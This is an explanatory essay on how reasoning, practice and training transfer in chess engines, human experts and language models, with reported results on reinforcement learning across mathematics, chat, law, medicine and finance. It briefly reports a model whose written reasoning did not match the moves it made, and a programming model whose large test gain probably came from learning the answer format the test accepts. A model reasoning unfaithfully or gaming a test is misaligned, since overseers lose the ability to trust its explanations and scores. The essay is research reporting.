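Leela without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with it. Leela's better heuristics made up for nearly all of AlphaZero's calculation, though Ruoss and colleagues caution that the systems differ in their training and in the information they receive. A newer Leela network plays at grandmaster level without search, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

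Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to imitate Stockfish, a very strong chess program that calculates. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from ten million human games, which would have taken one computer about 24 years. The network learned to predict these evaluations without any search, and against people in fast online games it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. But in the tournament it scored 2299 and Stockfish scored 2711, so the network did not turn all of Stockfish's calculation into heuristics.

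Language models allow another comparison because they can reason in words about any game. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested large general models against QUEEN, a small model they had trained for chess. QUEEN connects a language model that had seen little chess to a Leela network, so that the language model can use the patterns Leela learned. Bhaskar and colleagues then improved QUEEN over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, a second model merged the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN learned to produce that explanation directly.

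QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, just below the 2,730 of a typical grandmaster on the same scale. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2,201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2,071, although both could reason at length and had about a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The patterns from Leela were essential. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the Leela network with a written list of the pieces' positions, the rating of an early version of QUEEN dropped from 1,782 to 514, the rating of a model that had lost all its games.

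This is good evidence that in chess a large amount of general reasoning does not make up for specialised experience, at least at the level of those two models. But each model played only 32 games, and the general models were not novices, because they had read a great deal about chess. General models are also improving, and newer ones may be stronger. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, a rating of just 758. That test used different methods, so subtracting one rating from the other would be misleading, but the difference in method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

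A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with how it chose a move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, first trained a small model to name the best move directly, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It became a strong player, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it then made, presumably because a learned heuristic had picked the move. Models first trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning matched their moves.

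### Facts that nobody can derive

Everything in chess follows from the rules, so in principle enough calculation could replace all the patterns a master has learned. Most jobs don't have a complete set of rules to calculate from. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers worked out which signs they were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who knew only adult medicine would have misread those few, however well they reasoned.

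Better reasoning cannot remove this problem. Suppose two cafés have identical written descriptions, but customers of one would accept a higher price and customers of the other would leave. Any procedure that works only from the description, however clever, has to give both cafés the same advice, so it will be wrong about one of them. To find out which café can charge more, someone has to try the higher price, or at least ask the customers.

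Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviews research on human expertise to see what it implies for AI. On this account, experts have built detailed mental models of their domain, which they use to judge what is relevant and what to expect. Novices, by contrast, deliberate carefully over the options but often do badly because they don't know what to take into account.

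One of Sotala's examples is a firefighting lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and the fire was too quiet for one that hot. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement that the lieutenant hadn't known about.

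Sotala suggests that with more time, the lieutenant might have reasoned out that there was a fire below. But the reasoning would still have depended on knowing how hot and how loud a kitchen fire normally is. A person could in theory calculate some of this from physics, but in practice people learn it by fighting kitchen fires.

However, people can learn from observations that someone else made. Researchers wrote down the signs the nurses used, then taught them to new nurses. Missing information should therefore limit a language model mainly where nobody has written it down, as with the baker's feel for dough, or where it is about one particular customer, machine or colleague.

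Sotala also gives an example of a good reasoner making up for a lack of expertise by looking things up. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the most accurate participants, or "superforecasters", had no special expertise in most of the topics. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium, which would hint at poisoning. Flack did not know whether polonium would still be detectable after several years, so he read about how the tests work and concluded that enough could survive. He then listed who could have put it there (Israel, a Palestinian enemy, or someone who contaminated the body later to frame Israel) and considered what each possibility would require.

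Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. The common claim that they also beat professional intelligence analysts with access to secret data comes from a newspaper columnist's unnamed source, and the agencies have never confirmed it.

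This is evidence that general reasoning transfers, since Flack had no practice with polonium. But Flack needed facts about polonium that were available only because other people had done the experiments. The superforecasters also had a lot of practice at forecasting itself, on questions with definite answers that arrived within months.

### Feedback that comes slowly or misleads

Practice produces good heuristics only if the learner can find out what worked. Imagine a company with two ways of launching a product, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 55%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of trials of each option that it takes to tell them apart:

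n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference in success rates, and σ² is the variance of a single result, which measures how much results vary by chance. For something that succeeds about half the time, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. To detect a difference of 5 percentage points, n is about 16 × 0.25 / 0.05², or 1,600 trials per option and 3,200 in all. With that many trials, a standard statistical test will detect the difference about 80% of the time, and will give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference.

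A model learning to program can run 3,200 trials in 53 minutes if each takes one second to test, while a company that launches one product every quarter would need 800 years to run as many.

If the company settled for weaker evidence, it could try each method 100 times, which would take 50 years of quarterly launches. The better method would then have the better record about three times in four. Bigger differences take far fewer trials to detect, because the number required is inversely proportional to δ². Telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes only about 100 trials per option, but that is also 50 years of launches. Someone who runs a company for ten years sees 40 results, so their beliefs about launches must rest mostly on something other than those results.

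Even specialists have poor intuitions about sample size. Kahneman and Klein recall a study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in 1969, in which expert methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic experiments. The experts followed their intuition, ignored rules they certainly knew, and chose badly. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead. In this case, brief reasoning was better than a heuristic that years of experience had failed to correct.

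Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while Kahneman had studied people whose intuition failed. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when he made them.

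When the two compared their evidence, they agreed that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions:

- The environment has to be regular enough that there are signs which reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The person has to have had enough opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

A burning building meets the first condition, because it probably gives some warning before it collapses. The stock market mostly doesn't, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would buy it and the price would already have risen. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give much the same conditions and distinguish expertise, which comes from experience, from intelligence as pure reasoning ability. Sotala cites a meta-analysis which found that practice contributed more to performance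 in more predictable activities.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from plentiful feedback. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where a person learns with the setting where they later use what they learned. The information in the two settings matches closely in a *kind* environment but not in a *wicked* one. For example, an employer sees how the people they hired turn out but not how the rejected applicants would have done. An employer who wrongly rejects everyone with a gap in their work history will never see the evidence against doing so.

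The worst case is when the expert's own actions produce the evidence. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. To check, the doctor felt the patient's tongue, then moved on to the next patient without washing. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor was spreading the disease, so more experience would only have made the doctor more confident.

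If Kahneman and Klein are right, many human experts don't have good heuristics either. They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, physicists and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors fit both groups because they were good at some parts of the job and bad at others. An auditor might be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal, so it is not peculiar to machines.

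A simple rule sometimes does better than the expert it was based on. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the 11 test scales, then built a statistical model of that clinician that applied the same weights to every case. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, who had some knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

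A reasoner without experience would not necessarily be at a disadvantage in a job just because it has experienced practitioners. The disadvantage would be large in firefighting, but there might be none in stockbroking. It is unclear which of these research taste resembles more. A choice of research direction can take years to pay off, luck plays a large part, and scientists seldom find out what would have happened had they chosen another. But small experiments inside a project often give results within days, and scientists may well learn good heuristics from those.

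### No agreed standard of success

A learner who gets noisy feedback can eventually find the right answer by waiting for more of it, but on some tasks no amount of feedback is enough. If two editors disagree about a poem, asking a hundred more will show which view is more popular, but the poet may not think popularity makes a poem good.

The problem overlaps with missing feedback. Sotala's example is the intelligence analyst, who gets a different kind of question each time and may never learn which assessments were right. Some of those questions have secret answers, while others, such as those about culture, are partly matters of interpretation. The analyst can't improve much at either kind, and only the first would become learnable if the answers were released.

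A model can learn a skill poorly when its training doesn't check that skill, even if the standard is clear. While training QUEEN, Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to discard explanations that recommended worse moves, but they had no comparable check on the prose. QUEEN chose much better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations scored 2.76 on a five-point scale for how well they used chess concepts, while Sol's scored 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions passed from one round of training to the next. The comparison is only suggestive, because Sol was the judge and QUEEN's small language model may just write less well. The problem is also milder in chess than in poetry, where there is no fact to check like whether a move attacks two pieces at once.

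A learner without an outside standard has to rely on their own sense of whether an idea is good. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth (2025) treated this sense as one of two separate parts of intelligence. *Thought generation* is the unconscious process that brings an idea to mind. *Thought assessment* is the deliberate process of judging it, as when someone thinks an idea over and gradually realises it is worse than it seemed. Harth argued that language models had quickly become superhuman at generation but had no specialised part for assessment, which made them like a clever, well-read person who blurts out the first thing that occurs to them.

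Harth illustrated this with a puzzle. The solver must number seven cards in a circle so that four consecutive cards each sit between two cards with the same number, and the other three each sit between cards with different numbers. One solution is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2. An early version of GPT-4 immediately guessed a wrong answer. A later version wrote out its steps, but a single bad step usually ruined the result. The reasoning models of early 2025 checked their answers and started again when the check failed.

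Repeated checking can stand in for good judgement here because anyone can check whether seven numbers fit. Harth thought models would have much more trouble with reasoning that is hard to verify, such as choosing a career or research direction, and with inventing new concepts. Harth suggests that people who handle such questions well are good at seeing which parts of their experience are relevant when none obviously are. Harth calls this "philosophical intelligence" and admits that the idea is speculative, unfalsifiable and self-serving.

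In the essay, Harth also guessed that models could manage about four dependent steps of reasoning, expected the number to grow slowly, and so thought that AI able to match people at long research was probably more than ten years away. Several readers disagreed. One doubted that reasoning for three steps differed much from reasoning for a thousand. Another asked why assessment should be harder to build than anything else once companies knew it was the bottleneck and could spend billions on it. Harth replied that the brain has a lot of specialised machinery for assessment, and a third reader answered that the cortex is mostly uniform.

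The readers were right about long chains of reasoning. Within two years, language models were writing proofs with far more than a handful of steps. But Harth had placed mathematics in the easiest category because its results can be checked, so those proofs are weak evidence about the harder categories. The distinction between producing and assessing ideas is still useful, even if models need no separate part for assessment. A proof checker can do much of the assessing in mathematics, but a model writing a wedding speech has to rely on its own judgement, which it must have acquired somehow.

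### Which obstacles can more reasoning overcome?

When a problem is hard because there are many possibilities, more reasoning can make up for less practice, but the amount needed grows quickly. Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in the board game Hex, using programs like AlphaZero. A program with a tenth of the training computation needed about fifteen times as much search during play to reach the same strength. That much extra search is feasible for one or two tenfold cuts in training, but a program with a thousandth of the training would need more than three thousand times the search if the same rate held. With no learned guidance at all, the computation required approaches that of Levin's universal search. The rate probably differs between domains, and nobody has measured it for something like running a company.

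Reasoning can greatly reduce the number of observations needed to find missing facts, but some observations are still necessary. Suppose a cable has a break somewhere along its 1,000 metres. A technician who tests it one metre at a time may need a thousand tests. One who tests whether a signal reaches the middle, then keeps halving the faulty section in the same way, needs ten. A very good reasoner might therefore learn an unfamiliar job in weeks instead of years, as long as they can ask questions and try things out.

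The same is partly true of slow and noisy results. A company can test its launch methods in a hundred towns at once, which would cut 800 years to eight. If it halves σ by comparing similar towns, it needs only a fourth as many trials. It can also use an earlier sign of success, such as how many customers come back within a week, but finding out whether returning customers predict profits still takes several quarters of profits. In a wicked environment, reasoning can help where experience alone can't. The doctor with the unwashed hands could have stopped the harm by asking what else would explain the pattern, and then not touching some of the patients.

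If people disagree about what counts as success, neither more reasoning nor more practice will settle the disagreement. Reasoning can reveal contradictions in someone's standards, and a writer can learn through practice what one set of readers likes. Someone writing a wedding speech to please the bride's grandmother lacks information about her taste, which they might get by talking with her for an afternoon. But a speechwriter who wants the speech to be simply good has no test for whether they have succeeded.

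## Does training on checkable problems improve a model's open-ended work?

Training on checkable problems can improve a model's open-ended work, but the large gains occur in models that have not yet learned to hold a conversation. Models that already can usually improve only slightly, and sometimes their work gets worse. The evidence comes from a handful of experiments in which researchers trained copies of a model on different material and compared the results.

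### Separating the problems from the reward

RLVR and training with a reward model usually differ in the practice material as well as the reward, since developers mostly use mathematics or programming problems for RLVR and chat requests with a reward model. If a model gets better at conversation after training with a reward model, the cause could be the chat requests or the reward.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same learning method, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or chat requests, such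 as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without being given a correct answer.

Yin and colleagues then tested each copy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems; AIME, a harder mathematics contest; and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They also used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which contain open-ended requests. For these two, a larger language model compares each response with one from a version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

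| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (starting model)** | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| **Mathematics, answer check** | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| **Mathematics, reward model** | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| **Web questions, answer check** | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| **Web questions, reward model** | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
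| **Chat, reward model** | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every kind of training raised the mathematics and programming scores by similar amounts. The open-ended scores varied much more with the kind of training. On AlpacaEval 2, the copy trained on chat scored twice as high as the copy trained on mathematics with an answer check.

### The transfer ratios

Chat training raised the MATH500 score by 7.6 points, from 71.6 to 79.2, and mathematics training with an answer check raised it by 8.2 points, to 79.8. The transfer ratio, which is the gain from chat training divided by the gain from mathematics training, is therefore about 0.93. On AIME the gains were 4.0 and 6.6 points, a ratio of about 0.61.

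In the other direction, mathematics training raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, 71% of the 52.9-point gain from chat training. On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics training raised the score by 25.6 points, 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training.

Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs with a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already learned to follow instructions. The same calculation gives these ratios:

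| Transfer | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From chat to MATH500** | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| **From chat to AIME** | 0.61 | 1.44 | −0.43 |
| **From mathematics to Arena-Hard** | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| **From mathematics to AlpacaEval 2** | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The AIME row is mostly noise. The scores come from only 90 problems. When Yin and colleagues trained the 4B model twice on the same mixture of mathematics and chat, it scored 14.4 and 12.9 on AIME. That 1.5-point difference is more than half the 2.6-point gap between chat training and mathematics training. Neither kind of training changed Llama's AIME score by even one point.

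The last two rows are more informative. Mathematics training improved the two Qwen models on open-ended requests about half as much as chat training did, but it improved Llama very little.

### Learning to answer at all

The Qwen models probably gained so much because they started out so bad at conversation. Before mathematics training, 25.6% of the 4B model's responses on Arena-Hard ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterward. A model rewarded only when it reaches an answer has to learn to finish its responses, which helps with almost any request.

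Learning to finish responses can't explain the whole gain, however. If every response that hit the limit lost its comparison, the other 74.4% must have won about 36% of the time to produce the starting score of 26.5. Finishing every response, with no other improvement, would then have raised the score to about 36, but it rose to 64.2. The rest of the gain could come from better reasoning or from other basic habits, such as dealing with the request instead of repeating it.

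Llama already had those habits, and mathematics training raised its Arena-Hard score by only 1.2 points. Chat training raised it by 19.9, so the score had plenty of room to improve. This suggests that the Qwen models mostly gained basic competence at answering. But Llama also learned less mathematics than the Qwen models. Its MATH500 score rose by only 3.2 points, so it had little to transfer.

Yin and colleagues trained the 4B model on mathematics and then on chat, and it showed no sign of a head start from the mathematics. Such a head start might be expected if mathematics taught a skill that conversation also needs. The model scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, about the same as a copy trained on chat alone (79.4), but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, where the chat-only copy scored 61.2. The copy trained on both had trained for twice as long.

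### Why chat helped mathematics more

Surprisingly, a model can get better at competition mathematics by practising on travel questions. Only about 220 of the 5,000 chat prompts (4.4%) concerned mathematics or statistics.

One likely reason is that the model could already do much of the mathematics. With 1,000 chat prompts, its MATH500 score rose from 71.6 to 76.4, most of the improvement that 5,000 prompts gave. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept climbing, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. The larger sets also meant more rounds of training, so the number of prompts is not the only difference. A little training of almost any kind seems to have been enough to bring out mathematical ability the model had gained in pretraining, while good conversation seems to have required more specific training.

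Yin and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to format its final answers properly. Even at the start of training, the model reasoned correctly but formatted its answer badly on only 1.8% of MATH500 problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%. But they counted responses that got stuck repeating themselves as reasoning errors, so some of this improvement may come from the model learning to finish its responses.

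The reward model may also have helped. People generally prefer correct, carefully argued answers, so it probably rewarded good reasoning even without an answer key.

An answer check, by contrast, gives the same reward to a clear solution and a barely readable one if both end in the right number, so it doesn't train the model to write clearly, tactfully or with the reader's needs in mind. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were competition problems, but 12.7 points when they were the web questions. The gain was larger on the web questions because explanations of an economic idea, for example, can differ much more in ways that a reader would care about than correct solutions to a competition problem.

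Another weakness of these results is that the judge and the reward model are both language models and may share biases, such as one toward a certain tone. If they do, chat training would look better than it is, and the true ratios from mathematics to chat would be higher. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also rated the copy trained on chat higher, but the gap on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. Yin and colleagues did not report Gemini's scores for the starting model, so the ratios cannot be recalculated.

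### Transfer to law, medicine and finance

Medicine is far from mathematics, but many medical exam questions still have clear right answers. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer to domains of this kind. Because all its tests had answer keys, its results are evidence about how far reasoning transfers between subjects, but not direct evidence about open-ended tasks.

Researchers first compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the models scored on average 2.87 percentage points higher in the domains they had trained on and 3.19 points lower in other domains.

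Results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain, and six improved outside it. One programming model gained 30 points on programming and lost 23 on everything else. The share of problems it solved in a set of simple programming tasks rose from 0.5% to 76.8%, probably because it had learned to write its answers in a form the test accepts. Without this model, the average gain within the training domain would be 1.3 points, and the average loss outside it would be 2.0. The developers also used different methods and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain.

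Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 40,000 problems each. One copy got mathematics, one got programming, and one got questions that require knowledge of other subjects. The mathematics copy improved by 3.13 points on mathematics and got worse by 1.81 points on the rest. These are some of its scores outside mathematics:

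| Benchmark | Before | After mathematics training |
|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval (programming)** | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| **LegalBench (law)** | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| **PubMedQA (medical research)** | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| **MedQA (medical exams)** | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| **FinBench (finance)** | 52.0% | 44.7% |

Performance improved in programming, fell sharply in finance, and barely changed in law, while it rose on one medical test and fell on the other. This looks more like an absence of transfer, with a specific problem in finance, than a general loss of ability outside mathematics.

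The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics but worse at knowledge questions. A transfer ratio is meaningless here because its denominator, the direct gain, is negative. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions are too varied for practice on some to help with others, and that answering them involves most of the steps mathematics requires. The result also fits the idea that training mostly brings out mathematical ability a model already has.

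### Do similar domains share more?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by how similar the reasoning is in each pair of domains, much as Thorndike and Woodworth explained transfer in people by shared elements. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks. Another model labelled each step of its reasoning as one of eight types, such as planning, carrying out a calculation or checking a result. They then compared how often each type occurred in each domain, using the Jeffreys divergence:

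J = Σ (*p* − *q*) × log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of one type of step in the two domains, and the sum covers all the types. If the two domains have identical shares, J is 0. If calculation makes up 50% of the steps in one domain and 70% in the other, and all other steps count as a single type, J is about 0.17 with natural logarithms.

The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge questions. This fits the finding that mathematics training helped with programming more than with the other subjects.

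But similarity can't be the whole explanation. The divergence between two domains is the same in both directions, yet training on knowledge questions improved performance on mathematics and not the reverse. Eight types of step are also a very coarse description. A tax lawyer and a plumber might plan, act and check in the same proportions without being able to do each other's jobs.

### The same training can have opposite effects

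The model's starting point matters as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at most of the mathematics tests. On many other tasks, one improved while the other got worse:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
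| **AIME 2024 (mathematics)** | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| **GPQA-Diamond (science)** | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| **ACPBench (planning)** | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| **MC-TACO (common sense about time)** | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| **ToolUse (using software tools)** | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| **IFEval (following exact instructions)** | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

On planning and common sense, Qwen started well behind Gemma and ended close to it. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been trained as an assistant, so Qwen may again have been picking up basic competence. That explanation doesn't fit every result, since Qwen also started behind on tool use and fell further behind.

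Cheng and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They treat a response as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that work on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other tasks in proportion to how similar they look to the model. In their simplified mathematical model, the rule for a single training problem is

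new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (share on the training problem after training / share before)^*c*

where *c* measures how much the new task resembles the training problem, and the shares are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model solves the training problem by exact calculation half the time and by rough estimation half the time, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. On a new task with *c* = 0.5, the model calculated 30% of the time before training and estimated 70%. The new weights are 0.3 × √1.8 ≈ 0.40 for calculation and 0.7 × √0.2 ≈ 0.31 for estimation, so the model now calculates 56% of the time. Its score rises if the new task requires calculation and falls if the task requires estimation, even though it can still estimate.

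Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen's responses to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 responses to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as their theory predicts. About 13% of the later responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier ones. These strategies may not be new to the model, though, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

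The theory is plausible, but it explains results better than it predicts them. Nobody can yet work out *c* and the useful strategies for a given model and a new task, then use them to predict whether mathematics training will help.

When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its score on the medical exam questions rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can't have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so it must have become better at using what it already knew or at giving its answer in the required form. The model improved by an average of 1.41 points outside mathematics, whereas the DeepSeek model got worse.

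### Is mathematics a special source of reasoning?

If mathematics teaches reasoning in an unusually pure form, training on it should transfer better than other training. For *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that show the board as a grid of text symbols, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies on 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection covering algebra, geometry, graphs and other topics.

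The starting model solved 56.04% of the puzzles. It solved 58.98% after training on programming, 62.29% after mathematics, and 63.48% after games. Games transferred at least as well as mathematics on this test. But the 1.19-point lead is weak evidence that games transfer better, because each kind of training was run only once and mathematics was ahead when the models had to give much shorter answers.

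Some of the improvement again came from the model finishing more of its responses. The share that hit the length limit fell from 22.55% before training on games to 6.54% afterwards. The training brought no clear gain on competition mathematics, where the score went from 78.55% to 78.42%, or on repairing real software. All these tests are checkable, so the experiment doesn't show how training on games would affect essay writing.

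### A larger model that could already converse

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of a model that was already a competent assistant. The paper is about rewarding a model with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria, but the researchers also trained a copy on mathematics for comparison. They started from a version of Qwen2.5-32B already trained on examples of good responses, and tested it on moral reasoning, Chinese legal work and puzzles told as stories.

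| | Moral reasoning | Legal work | Story puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 50.74 | 53.97 | 64.51 | 56.41 |
| **Mathematics training** | 53.01 | 50.96 | 52.10 | 52.02 |
| **Mathematics training with a penalty for length** | 48.74 | 54.01 | 65.46 | 56.07 |

Without the penalty, the model's chains of reasoning grew to an average of 62,000 characters, and 66% of its responses to the story puzzles hit the length limit. Mathematics training caused endless responses here, although it had stopped them in the Qwen base models. With the penalty, the average was almost exactly what it had been before. Each result comes from a single run, so the small rises and falls could be chance, but there is no sign of useful transfer, which agrees with the result for Llama.

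Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy on ordinary requests but rewarded only what a program could check, such as whether a response met a formatting rule. Its score for following exact instructions rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its score fell from 71.0 to 63.8 on difficult Arena-Hard requests and from 51.6 to 42.5 on creative writing. Training on open-ended requests evidently doesn't help if the reward doesn't measure what makes the responses good, and the unmeasured qualities can decline.

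Training with a reward model is not reliable either. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the responses grew so long that the Arena-Hard score fell to 25.8. With a length penalty, the score was 71.4, barely higher than the starting model's. Yin and colleagues gained more than 50 points from this kind of training, partly because their model started with such a low score. A transfer ratio can therefore look high just because direct training worked badly, so ratios are safest to compare within a single experiment.

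### How much more practice would transfer take?

If mathematics training gives part of the benefit of direct training, a developer could try to make up the difference with more mathematics. In a forum comment, Pfau guessed, without data, that training outside a domain most likely takes between 3 and 10 times as many samples as training inside it. The guess was for closely related tasks, such as practising on olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. Pfau added that the factor wouldn't be constant, because extra practice in a narrow domain helps less and less.

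Matching direct practice on chat seems to take a much larger multiple of checkable samples, if it is possible at all. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,000 chat prompts gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 34.8, while training on 5,000 mathematics problems gave 29.9. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained with answer checks on 230,000 questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3. Since 230 times as many samples didn't match direct practice, rewarding checkable answers probably doesn't teach the relevant skill, even slowly.

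Pfau's range could still be right for tasks as closely related as proving a theorem and judging a proof, because none of these experiments tested such a pair.

### From small models to the strongest ones

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were short. Small models are useful for finding out what can happen, because researchers can train many copies and change one thing at a time. In these experiments, training on chat could improve mathematics, training on mathematics could make other abilities worse, and training on the same problems could have opposite effects on two models. At least some of this probably applies to larger models.

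The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. When model size increased from four to eight billion parameters, the ratio from mathematics to Arena-Hard fell from 0.71 to 0.59, and the ratio to AlpacaEval 2 stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within several families and found no clear sign that transfer improves with size. But these comparisons cover a tiny part of the range between a small model and the strongest ones.

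Short runs seem mainly to bring out abilities from pretraining, so they may also miss the kind of learning that matters most. A much longer run could teach habits that a small model never acquires, such as noticing that a plan has failed and starting again, and those might be useful in open-ended work. Yin and colleagues couldn't have seen this, because their models didn't reason at length before answering. Longer training could equally make a model more specialised. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between mathematics and other domains widened as training went on and then levelled off.

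The open-ended tests also use short tasks that are quick to judge. A model answers a chat request in a minute or so, and another model can compare two replies immediately. Nobody can judge a choice of research direction that quickly, so a model could do well on Arena-Hard and still have poor research taste.

The strongest models' performance can't by itself show whether training on checkable problems improves open-ended work, because developers often combine answer checks with reward models. If a model trained both ways writes good legal advice, it may have learned this from direct practice instead of from mathematics. To measure transfer at that scale, a developer would need a comparison copy trained without legal practice.

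## How uneven are the strongest models today?

The strongest models of late 2026 have proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but most of the freelance and office work they produce is still worse than a paid professional's. In forecasting, they are close to the best human forecasters. "Human level" means something different in each case, because the comparison groups range from MBA students to the world's best mathematicians.

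### Mathematics

In January 2026, the logician Jeremy Avigad was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. In February, eleven mathematicians published a set of research problems called First Proof, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced surprisingly good results before the solutions came out eight days later. In November, Avigad reported in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had suddenly become very good at proving theorems and was disrupting mathematicians' daily work.

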